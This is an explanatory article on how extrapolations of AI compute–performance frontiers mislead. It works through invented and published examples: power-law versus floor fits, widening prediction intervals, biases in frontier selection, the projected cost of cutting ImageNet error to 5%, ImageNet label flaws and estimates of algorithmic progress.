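# Extrapolating compute–performance frontiers of AI models beyond the data: how projections mislead and how to report their uncertainty

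## What a compute–performance frontier is and what can go wrong when it is extended

A compute–performance frontier shows the best performance that AI models have reached at each level of training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers plot many models by compute and performance, fit a curve to the best of them, and then often extend the curve to amounts of compute that no one has used yet. Large models are very expensive to train and small ones are cheap, so if the curve held beyond the small models, a company could use it to predict a large model's performance before paying to train it.

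Extrapolation means using a fitted curve outside the range of its data, and statisticians warn students against it. Penn State's *Extrapolation*, a page from an online statistics course, describes researchers who counted bacterial colonies on plates with up to 5.80 ml of urine. Their fitted line predicted 34.8 colonies at 11.60 ml, but when they ran the experiment, they counted about 15. A general warning like this is not much use for AI models, because the reason to fit the curve is to learn about models that don't exist yet. It is more useful to know how such extrapolations fail, by how much and in which direction.

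Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Loss is the average prediction error that training reduces; for a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In the examples below, error is the share of test items a model gets wrong.

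### Picking out the frontier

Here are eight invented models, all tested on the same images.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^18 | 40.0% |
| B | 3 × 10^18 | 42.5% |
| C | 10^19 | 30.6% |
| D | 5 × 10^19 | 33.0% |
| E | 10^20 | 23.9% |
| F | 4 × 10^20 | 26.0% |
| G | 10^21 | 19.2% |
| H | 10^22 | 15.9% |

The Pareto frontier consists of the models whose error is lower than that of every model above them in the table, which are A, C, E, G and H. No other model has both lower compute and lower error than any of these five. Model B drops out because it took three times as much compute as A and has a higher error. D and F drop out because they took more compute and have higher errors than C and E, respectively. People also use "frontier" for a curve fitted to the five points.

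The observed range is the span that the models cover, from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP in compute and from 40.0% down to 15.9% in error. It is also limited in ways the table doesn't show, such as when the models were built and how much data they used.

Real frontiers are built in much the same way, from more models. In *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. They did more than 6,000 training runs, saved copies of each model during training, and discarded every copy that another one beat at equal or lower compute. They then fitted a curve to the lower-compute part of the frontier and checked it against the higher-compute part. This is a back-test, which means fitting a curve to smaller or earlier models and testing it on larger or later ones whose results are already known.

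### Power laws, floors and sigmoids

The curve that researchers reach for most often is a power law:

error = A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. Multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies error by a fixed factor. If α is 0.10, ten times the compute multiplies error by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or 1,024 times when α is 0.10. On log-log axes the curve is a straight line, which is easy to extend, and that is probably much of why people are tempted to do it.

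A pure power law heads towards zero error, which may be out of reach. Some of the labels in an image test are wrong, and nobody can predict the next word of a text every time. Researchers therefore often add a floor E, an error that the curve approaches but never goes below:

error = E + A · C^(−α)

When error has a floor E, only the excess (error minus E) follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, technical note, October 2026) defines the power law as a constant slope of log excess loss against log compute, data or model size. It also redraws an older picture of how error falls as training data grows. Error starts on a plateau where the model is just guessing, passes through a power-law stretch, and ends on a second plateau at the floor. A single exponent fits only the middle stretch, and anyone with data only from that stretch has to guess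 where it ends.

Test scores need a different shape, because a score cannot pass 100%. The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling:

score = c / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

The ceiling is c, the midpoint m and the steepness k. Far below the midpoint, the curve is nearly the exponential c · e^(k(log C − m)), so a low ceiling with an early midpoint gives almost the same scores as a high ceiling with a late midpoint. The ceiling can therefore hardly be estimated from scores at the bottom of the S-curve. Ignoring the ceiling is worse, though. Hog and colleagues point out that unconstrained formulas can produce scores outside the range the test allows, and they avoid this by fitting a power law with a floor to one minus the score.

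### How fast the error band grows

A confidence interval is a range for a fitted quantity, such as the slope of a line or its height at some point. A prediction interval is a range for the result of one new model, so it also has to cover the scatter between models and is always wider. The bootstrap estimates such ranges by drawing thousands of random samples from the observed models, allowing repeats, and refitting the curve to each sample to see how much the results vary.

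For a straight line there is an exact formula. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the standard error of a prediction at a point x as

s · sqrt(1 + 1/n + (x − mean)²/Sxx)

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, n is the number of points, "mean" is the average of their x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 under the root stands for the scatter of the new model itself. The 1/n is the uncertainty in the height of the line. The last term is the uncertainty in its slope, which does more damage the further out one goes.

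The five frontier models in the table are at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. The base-10 logarithm of compute, x, is therefore 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, with a mean of 20 and Sxx = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. At 10^22 FLOP, the edge of the data, the standard error is s · sqrt(1 + 0.2 + 0.4), or 1.26 s. At 10^26 FLOP it is s · sqrt(1 + 0.2 + 3.6), or 2.19 s. The standard error less than doubles, although 10^26 FLOP is ten thousand times the compute of the largest observed model.

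A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the five errors has a slope of −0.100 and accounts for 99.5% of their variation. The scatter s is about 0.0125 on the log scale, or 3% of the error. Extended to 10^26 FLOP, the line gives an error of 6.1%. With only five points, the 95% prediction interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from 5.0% to 7.5%.

More data would shrink the standard error further. With 1,000 models at the same five compute levels, 200 at each, Sxx rises to 2,000 and the standard error at 10^26 FLOP falls to 1.01 s, almost the same as at the center of the data, even though the forecast is four orders of magnitude beyond the data. This is unreasonably small because the formula accounts for uncertainty about where the line runs but not about whether the relationship is linear. Penn State lists linearity among the conditions for using the formula and also requires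 the new point to lie within the range of the data. A forecast at 10^26 FLOP is outside that range, and the relationship may not be linear that far out. The bootstrap also leaves out this uncertainty when every refit uses the same kind of curve.

### Two curves that agree until the data stop

Write x for compute divided by 10^18 FLOP, and compare a pure power law with one that has a floor of 8%.

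| Compute (FLOP) | 0.40 · x^(−0.10) | 0.08 + 0.32 · x^(−0.152) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10^20 | 25.2% | 23.9% |
| 10^22 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10^24 | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| 10^26 | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| 10^30 | 2.5% | 8.5% |

Between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, the two curves differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Real models with the same compute can easily differ by more than that, so data from ten or twenty models would often not be enough to tell which curve is right. At 10^26 FLOP the gap is 3.6 points, and at 10^30 one curve predicts more than three times the error of the other.

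The five frontier errors in the first table are values of the curve with the floor, rounded to 0.1 percentage points, with no noise added. The straight line still fitted them almost perfectly, and the 95% interval at 10^26 FLOP ran from 5.0% to 7.5%, although the right answer was 9.9%.

Forecasters knew about this problem long before AI. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, a review of forecasting practice, found that intervals tend to be too narrow, largely because forecasters search for the best-fitting model and then calculate as if they had always known it was true. In a case he retells from Draper (1995), ten economic models used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total uncertainty came from within the chosen model, and analysts normally report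 only that part. The 20% figure probably doesn't carry over to AI, because oil prices depend on wars and cartels in a way that training loss doesn't, but treating the chosen model as certain is a mistake in both cases. Growth curves, the family to which sigmoids belong, seem to be an especially bad case. Chatfield mentions a comparison of three methods in which the bootstrap intervals were "far too narrow".

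People do fit the floor along with the formula's other parameters, but the fitted value may have little to do with the real floor. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) collected 117 published frontiers that plot error against compute, model size, delay or energy use. The median frontier has 11 models. In the median fit, the floor made up 96% of the error, which would leave these models almost nothing to gain. Ignatov then simulated frontiers with a true floor of exactly zero and fitted the same formula to them. The fitted floor ranged from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the shape of the simulated curve. A high fitted floor may therefore mean that progress is about to stop, but it may equally mean that the curve bends in a way the formula can match only by including a floor that doesn't exist.

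Predictive accuracy inside the data doesn't settle which curve to trust beyond it either. Ignatov also tried a differently shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters, and tested both curves by leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the rest. Over some 2,000 such predictions, the median error was 2.57% for the new curve and 2.60% for the standard one. Most of the left-out models had neighbours on both sides, so these predictions rarely tested the curves beyond the data.

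The same thing happens with language models under better-controlled conditions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a power law with a floor to several separate samples, each of 128 training runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, and their floors varied greatly. Because every fit used the same formula and the same way of training, these differences came from chance alone. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that comparing two kinds of model by extending their curves far enough amounts to comparing two estimates of a floor, and that such estimates are unreliable until the curve has begun to level off.

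Their own case study had this problem. They compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models. One normalizes its signals before each processing step ("pre-norm") and the other does so afterwards ("post-norm"). Pre-norm did better at every size they explored. Which version won at larger scale depended on whether the two were assumed to share a floor, which could not be determined from the data. With separate floors, the extended curves eventually crossed and post-norm won, while with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead.

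Zhao and Ren combine the two sources of error. They generate artificial pilot runs, fit the excess loss above a fixed floor, and draw a 90% band around the extended line. The band widens with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, because any error in the exponent is multiplied by that logarithm. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast excess six orders of magnitude from the middle of the data is off by a factor of 10^0.06, or 15%, which is tolerable. But the band covers only the average loss at each level of compute, and it holds only if the floor and the power law are both right. If the floor also has to be estimated from the data, it adds its own uncertainty, and the estimates of the floor and the exponent depend on each other. In the two curves above, when the floor rises from zero to 8%, the exponent has to rise from 0.10 to 0.152 to stay near the same points. Because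 the pilot runs are artificial, the analysis shows how the errors combine but not how large they are for any real family of models.

### Frontier points are a special sample

Each frontier model is the best of all the attempts made at its level of compute, though so far we have treated these models as ordinary data points. The best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few, even when nothing else differs.

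The size of the effect is easy to work out if results at a given level of compute follow a normal distribution. The best of n draws then lies, on average, this many standard deviations above the mean:

n · ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of falling below z. According to the lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, this is 0.85 for three draws and 2.51 for 100. (*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 1.693 and 5.015 for the distance between the worst draw and the best, which is twice as much, as it should be.)

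Now suppose that a typical model's error falls with compute as a power law with an exponent of 0.10, and that models with equal compute scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the log10 scale, or about 12% of the error. A hundred teams each train a model at 10^18 FLOP, and three teams each train one at 10^22. The best small model beats the typical one by 0.125 on the log scale, but the best large model does so by only 0.042. A line through these two records has an exponent of 0.079. Extending it from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP gives a 52% fall in error, compared with 60% if equal numbers of models had been trained at both scales. An observed frontier can therefore flatten because fewer models are trained at high compute, even when the true frontier stays straight.

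Fewer models have been trained at the highest levels of compute. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models, had identified 33 trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The developers of many of these models did not disclose enough to calculate the compute, so Epoch AI estimated it for several of them from benchmark scores, using a sigmoid fitted to other models. On models with known compute, such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Including these estimates in a plot of score against compute would also be partly circular, because they were themselves derived from scores.

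The effect of the number of tries depends on how widely results scatter, which changes with model size. Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. A 95% chance of at least one such result would therefore require 37 random tries with the small model and 10 with the larger one. Large models seem less sensitive to poor tuning, so having only three tries at the largest size may be less of a problem than the normal distribution implies.

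This can also cause the opposite error. If a laboratory tries only a few hyperparameter combinations at every model size, its small models fall further short of their best than its large ones, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues could not see a power law with 4 or 16 combinations per size. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it predicted larger models accurately only with 256. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the points came from a public collection of other people's models or from a tuning sweep inside one laboratory, because the two can be biased in opposite directions.

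A model can also set a record by luck on the test data. Hog and colleagues picked frontier models using between 1 and 20 sets of test data, then scored the same models on a set not used in the choice. With few sets, the chosen models looked better than they were. The gap between the two scores shrank to the size of the ordinary fitting error at 8 sets for one measure of performance, but only at 20 for another. A close fit did not reveal the problem, because the curve was fitted to the inflated records. Problems like this are one reason some researchers fit a high quantile of all models instead of the records.

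### Four ways of leaving the observed range

Extrapolating to more compute is the obvious way to go beyond the range of the data, and the forecasts are sometimes very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports on models of particle collisions. The researchers fitted a loss formula to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, covering 136 combinations of budget and model size, and kept the best result for each combination after trying several learning rates. They then trained five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. Conditions were about as favorable as they get. The forecasts were of loss, one team ran everything, and the recipe (everything about training except the amount of compute, including architecture, data, settings and later fine-tuning) stayed the same. The extrapolation also covered only about two orders of magnitude,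 compared with four in the invented example.

A forecast for 2030 depends on how much compute people will buy by then and on algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. A frontier fitted to models from several years tends to mix the effects of compute and algorithmic progress, because the later models usually had both more compute and better recipes. Its slope then includes gains that came from the recipes, so someone who trains a much larger model with today's recipe should expect a smaller improvement than the curve predicts.

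A projection can also leave the range of the data by estimating how much compute a higher score would take, and this estimate is much more sensitive to the choice of curve than it looks. For an error of 10%, the pure power law gives 10^24 FLOP and the curve with the floor gives 8.4 × 10^25, about 80 times as much. The two curves are less than two percentage points apart at 10^24 FLOP, but where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in error corresponds to a huge difference in compute. An error of 5% takes about 10^27 FLOP under the power law and is impossible to reach with a floor of 8%.

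The last way is the easiest to miss, because every input can stay within its own range. Suppose a laboratory has trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, always on 20 tokens per parameter, so its datasets range from 200 million to 20 billion tokens. A model of 10 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is within the sampled ranges of size, data and compute. But it sees 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times as many as any model in the sample, and formulas that predict loss from size and data together will still give a value for it.

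Such combinations can include inputs that researchers did not think to vary. Hog and colleagues train tabular models on artificial tables, and a researcher could easily set the maximum table size once and forget about it. On their frontier, the best maximum number of rows and columns grew with compute. Models trained with a fixed range of table sizes, whether small or wide, fell short of the frontier they got by letting the range vary. If a team chose the setting on small models and kept it while scaling up, its large models would fall short of the curve extrapolated from the small ones.

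## The projected cost of cutting ImageNet error to 5 percent

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to test how well a program recognizes what a picture shows. Each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, such as "syringe", "wall clock" or "kuvasz" (a breed of dog). Models learn from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then label 50,000 others. Top-1 error is the share of those 50,000 for which the model's first guess differs from the dataset's label. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest, and most later contestants adopted the same approach. For a decade, ImageNet scores were the usual measure of progress in computer vision.

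In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues searched 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks for each model's error and compute, and fitted curves to what they found. ImageNet had the longest history and the most data. The best ImageNet model at the time had a top-1 error of 11.5%, and they projected the compute, money and carbon emissions needed to reach 5% and 1%.

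### Fitting error to compute across published models

Few papers reported training compute, so Thompson and colleagues used two substitutes. Compute per pass is the number of operations a network needs to process one image. Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and by the training time. Hardware burden is much closer to training compute, but fewer papers gave the details needed to calculate it. Of the 166 ImageNet models they found, the regression on compute per pass included 51 and the one on hardware burden only 13.

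For the 51 models, a straight line fitted to log error against log compute per pass has a slope of −0.11. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, compute grows as the ninth power of performance (1/0.11 is about 9), so halving the error takes 2^9, or 512, times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute. The line accounts for 43% of the variation in error.

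This line describes the average model. To get closer to a frontier, Thompson and colleagues also fitted a line to the best tenth of models at each level of compute. On that line, compute grows as the 11th power of the factor by which error falls, so halving the error takes about 2,000 times the compute.

They compared these powers with a theoretical minimum. A typical prediction error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. Deep learning works well when a network has more parameters than examples, so the network has to grow fourfold too. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so halving the error takes at least 16 times the compute, a fourth-power relationship. They took the gap between the fourth power and the ninth as a sign that much better methods might exist.

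### Two curves through the same thirteen models

The projections use two kinds of curve, a power law, which the paper calls polynomial, and a curve it calls exponential. The published coefficients reproduce the exponential projections if performance, measured as 1/error, rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each increase of 1 in performance then multiplies the compute required by about 14. Performance is 8.7 at an error of 11.5%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%.

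| Top-1 error | Curve | Compute (FLOP) | Cost (US dollars) | Carbon dioxide (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (best in 2020) | either | 10^23 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| 5% | power law | 10^28 | 10^11 | 10^10 |
| 5% | exponential | 10^36 | 10^19 | 10^19 |
| 1% | power law | 10^37 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 1% | exponential | 10^129 | 10^112 | 10^112 |

Thompson and colleagues wrote that the power law and exponential forms had "roughly equivalent statistical fits" but quite different extrapolations, which seems to merit more attention than any single number in the table. On the 13 ImageNet models, the power law accounts for 45% of the variation and the exponential form for 48%, each on its own scale. Their projections differ by eight orders of magnitude at 5% error and by 92 at 1% error, where the exponential form projects more carbon dioxide than there is matter in the observable universe.

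The more optimistic curve needs 10^5 times more compute to get from 11.5% to 5%. That figure comes from the 13 models with a known hardware burden, for which the slope is −0.07 and the power about 14. The ninth power would give only about 1,800 times, and the confidence interval of 7 to 13.9 belongs to the other regression. For the 13 models, the published statistics imply an interval from roughly the 8th power to the 50th, or from about a thousand times more compute to 10^18 times. Even if the power law holds, these data barely constrain the compute needed for a 5% error.

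The supplement also contains a much more optimistic curve, though nobody used it for a projection. Fitted to the 51 models, it has error itself falling by 6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute per pass. It accounts for 36% of the variation, against 43% for the power law. Extrapolating it implies that 5% error would take only about 12 times as much compute per pass as 11.5% error, and that zero error would take about 80 times as much. The zero-error prediction is not credible, and compute per pass is not training compute. But the curve fits the same kind of data only somewhat worse than the power law does, and it makes 5% error look cheap to reach rather than impossible.

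### What the projections were for

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They wrote that the costs would be prohibitive, that people were working hard on more efficient methods, and that the projections gave a sense of how large the improvements would have to be. They predicted that deep learning would not reach the targets if current trends continued, and that reaching them would take a fundamental redesign.

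*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), a popular version of the projection published in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, extrapolated the recent fall in error to 5% by 2025. It projected that training such a model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. The article gave the power-law projection but omitted the exponential one, and it presented the $100 billion figure alongside ninth-power scaling. But if training cost grew as the ninth power, a cost of about $1 million in 2020 would imply a cost of about $2 billion for the model with 5% error.

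Thompson and colleagues asked whether it is reasonable to extrapolate across so many orders of magnitude, and answered "Yes and no." They conceded that the predictions were not precise, but argued that "with such eye-watering results, they don't need to be". This is a fair defence when every plausible curve gives an absurd price, as both of their curves do for the 1% target. For the 5% target, whether the defence holds depends on the choice of curve and regression, and on when the cost is estimated.

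### The objection from controlled experiments, and a revised price

When the first version of Thompson and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2020, a critic on an online forum complained that it ignored nearly all existing scaling experiments. In those experiments, researchers train one kind of model at many sizes and change little else, so they can see the effect of compute alone. Thompson and colleagues had instead gathered results from the literature, where larger models also tend to be newer and to use better training methods.

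In a section added to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2022, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argue that a steep slope within one family of models may only mean that its small members perform badly. They imagine a model that becomes useless if it trains with one operation fewer. It would appear to scale extremely well, but this would not show what more compute would do. They also discuss NASNet, a family of image models whose compute grows with only about the fifth power of performance. Extending NASNet's trend line to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the record. No such NASNet had appeared, which they took as a sign that the trend would not hold.

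The point about small models is good, and it fits the finding of Lourie and colleagues that too little tuning makes a scaling line too steep. The missing NASNet is weaker evidence, since it may be missing only because nobody trained it. A better example is EfficientNet, a family that stays close to the best known results at every size. Its power is 12.3, compared with 12.2 for the whole field measured the same way. Still, the critic had a point about mixed causes, and adding a yearly trend for better algorithms, discussed in the next section, only partly solves that problem.

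The revision also used better data. Thompson and colleagues estimated the total operations used to train 80 ImageNet models and found an exponent of about 12, with an interval of 10.6 to 14.1. Compute accounted for 71% of the variation. The best tenth of models gave nearly the same exponent, 11.9.

With the new data, the projected requirements for 5% error under the power law fell to 10^26 FLOP and about $1 billion, a hundredth of the 2020 figures. Under the exponential form, the compute fell from 10^36 to 10^30 FLOP. For 1% error, it fell from 10^37 to 10^33 FLOP under the power law and from 10^129 to 10^92 FLOP under the exponential form. Two years of additional models and a better measure of compute moved the estimates by between two and 37 orders of magnitude, and neither version's table of projections gives any range.

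A billion dollars is a lot to spend on an image classifier, but it is feasible. By mid-2025 developers had trained at least 33 models with 10^25 FLOP or more, which is within a factor of ten of the revised compute estimate, though nobody seems to have spent that much on ImageNet. Reaching 1% error would still cost $10^16 on the cheaper curve, about a hundred times the world's yearly economic output.

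Object detection, where a model draws boxes around the things in a picture, allows something closer to a back-test. In 2020 the lowest error on MS COCO, the standard test, was 46.7%, and the power law implied that reaching 38.7% would take several thousand times more compute. By 2022 the lowest error had fallen to 38.7%. The revised curve puts that error at about 10^22 FLOP, less than the 10^23 that the 2020 curve gave for 46.7%. The comparison is rough, because the two curves rest on different models and different ways of estimating compute. But the estimate for 38.7% error fell by more than four orders of magnitude in two years, which is hard to put down to measurement alone, and better methods probably explain most of the drop.

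### Why a 5 percent error may not be worth reaching

The best ImageNet result in the 2022 revision is a top-1 error of 9.0% (91.0% accuracy), from CoCa, a model trained on images paired with text. Progress since then seems to have been slow, and error did not fall to the 5% projected from the trend for 2025. Thompson and colleagues had said that the targets were out of reach without better methods, and in that sense they were right. But this doesn't confirm their cost estimate, because nobody is known to have tried to reach 5%, and by 2022 it was no longer clear that a 5% error would mean anything.

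The problem is ImageNet's labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) describes incorrect labels, overlapping classes, duplicate images, and differences between the training and test images. Many images also show objects from several of the 1,000 classes but carry only one label. If a photograph shows a desk and a monitor but is labelled "desk", a model that answers "monitor" makes a top-1 error.

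Researchers had already used 20,000 of the images to build a more forgiving test that accepts any label experts judged valid. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined the mistakes that a model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy still made on this test. Five reviewers checked all 676 apparent mistakes, consulting one another and sometimes searching the web. In one case they recognized a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and concluded that the model had correctly called a yellow car a cab. They decided that 298 of the 676 (44%) should not count as mistakes, because the model was right, the case was unclear or the label was at fault. This raised the model's accuracy on the test from 96.3% to 97.9%. A second model, with 90.9% top-1 accuracy, reached 98.6%.

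By this measure both models had passed the 5% target in 2022, with errors of 2.1% and 1.4%. Reviewers still called about 40% of the first model's remaining mistakes obvious ones that a person would be unlikely to make. The cost curves projected the cost of reducing top-1 error, but most of the 9 or 10 points that remained seemed to be disagreements about labels.

Models did less well under a more recent relabelling. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 test images from 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). The original label was not among the new ones for 9.6% of the images, and another 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The strongest model they tested, EVA-02, scored 90.1% on the old labels and 90.0% on the new ones, even though the new ones allow several right answers per image. It scored 96.4% on the images where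 the annotators confirmed the original label as the only correct one.

The two relabellings probably disagree because people reviewed different selections of images. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only images that a model had apparently got wrong, so their corrections could hardly lower its score. They acknowledge that they never checked images where the models agreed with a wrong label. Kisel and colleagues checked every image in their classes, and EVA-02 lost credit on about 5.8% of them because it had given the original label, which the annotators rejected. Their labels are also open to revision. When annotators re-examined images where the new labels left out the original one and GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, they adopted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

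If the new labels are roughly right, a top-1 error of 5% on these classes would be a strange achievement, because a model could reach it only by learning the habits of the people who labelled ImageNet, including their mistakes. The annotators rejected the original label for nearly 14% of the images, so even a model that matched the dataset on every other image would have to reproduce the rejected label on almost two-thirds of these. The 1% target is even stranger. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the 50,000 test images, or 1.59%, are exact copies of training images, and that every one of them has a different label in the training set. A model with a 1% error would have to contradict the training label on more than a third of them.

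## Predicted frontiers for matching well-known image classifiers

Thompson and colleagues fitted error to compute alone, so their slope for compute included gains from better training methods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, added training data and the date as variables. They extended Thompson and colleagues' collection of ImageNet results and fitted one formula to the accuracy of 124 classifiers. They then used the formula to plot the combinations of compute and data that should be enough to match the accuracy of each of several well-known classifiers in successive years.

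The curves they call Pareto frontiers are predictions, and nobody had trained most of the models on them. They warn in the caption that the curves "could be extrapolating the model beyond its domain of validity". The fitted coefficients are public, so anyone can work out where that happens.

### A sigmoid for compute times a sigmoid for data

The formula, with the point estimates filled in, is

accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

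C = 0.889 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute / 4.7 × 10^17)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(images / 1.28 × 10^6)

The two divisors are AlexNet's training compute in FLOP and its number of training images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Each sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, and accuracy cannot exceed the smaller one, so the data term limits accuracy however much compute a classifier gets.

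| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% interval | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 | compute term for AlexNet in 2012 |
| α_year | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 | yearly improvement in the use of compute |
| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 | effect of more compute |
| β₁ | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 | data term for AlexNet in 2012 |
| β_year | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 | yearly improvement in the use of data |
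| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 | effect of more images |
| ln δ | −2.160 | −2.410 to −2.090 | scatter between classifiers |

When a sigmoid is close to 1, it falls short of 1 by about e^(−C) or e^(−D), so the shortfall is a power law in compute or data. Ten times the compute then cuts the compute shortfall by about 30%, and a year of better methods cuts it by about 15%. Ten times the images cuts the data shortfall by about 14%, and a year of better methods cuts it by only 2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

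The last row gives δ, the standard deviation of the scatter in the log-odds, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). Its value of 0.115 amounts to about 1.8 percentage points for a classifier with 80% accuracy.

The formula sets no minimum error, so it predicts 100% accuracy with unlimited compute and data, even though ImageNet has label errors. In replies to comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a co-author accepted that this was probably not exactly right. The co-author thought it mattered little for questions about the past decade, but added that "out-of-distribution inference is a totally different game" and that the formula should not be trusted there.

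### AlexNet's budget ten years later

For AlexNet, C is 0.889 and D is 1.783. Their sigmoids are 0.709 and 0.856, and the product, which is the predicted accuracy, is 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%. With the same compute and images in 2022, C rises to 2.479 and D to 1.973. Their sigmoids are 0.923 and 0.878, and the predicted accuracy is 81%.

Few researchers in 2022 had reason to train a classifier on a 2012 compute budget, but some earlier runs came close. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) presents better training procedures for ResNet-50, a popular network from 2015, and applies them to other networks. The procedure that uses the least compute makes 100 passes through ImageNet with small images. The compute figures below are rough estimates from the published operation counts, adjusted for image size.

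| Network | Compute relative to AlexNet | Predicted accuracy for 2021 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.9 | 79.6% | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1.6 | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 81.0% | 78.1% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 4.9 | 81.3% | 81.2% |

All the predictions are too high, but none by much more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scatter. Wightman and colleagues warn that their procedures were not tuned for networks other than ResNet-50, so the EfficientNets could probably have done a little better.

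This is a fairly good result for a formula used outside its range. It is also partly an out-of-sample test, because Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations of older networks and networks designed by automated search, such as the EfficientNets, from their data. This evidence suggests that the prediction of 81% for AlexNet's budget in 2022 was slightly optimistic but not absurd.

### Effective compute and the halving time

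The formula does much worse at predicting the least compute needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had already measured this directly by retraining popular networks with little tuning and counting the operations each one needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. (Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses.) GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet 25 times less, and EfficientNet-B0, in 2019, 44 times less. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

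Even a direct measurement like this depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the saving would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Smoothing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold.

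Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra operations. They asked how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in that time and methods had become 25 times more efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. This estimate extrapolates an efficiency gain measured on one low-compute image classifier to vastly larger runs, often on other tasks. They called that part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They also thought 25 was probably too low, partly because machine translation had become about 60 times more efficient in three years.

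In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, effective compute doubles whenever better methods add as much to C as a doubling of real compute would. That takes ln 2 · α_compute / α_year years. With the point estimates it comes to 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. Their headline figure is the mean over bootstrap samples, 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. (They also describe the ratio α_year / α_compute as growth of about 101% a year, which sounds like one doubling a year. Because the logarithms are natural, a ratio of 1.01 actually means growth by a factor of about 2.7.)

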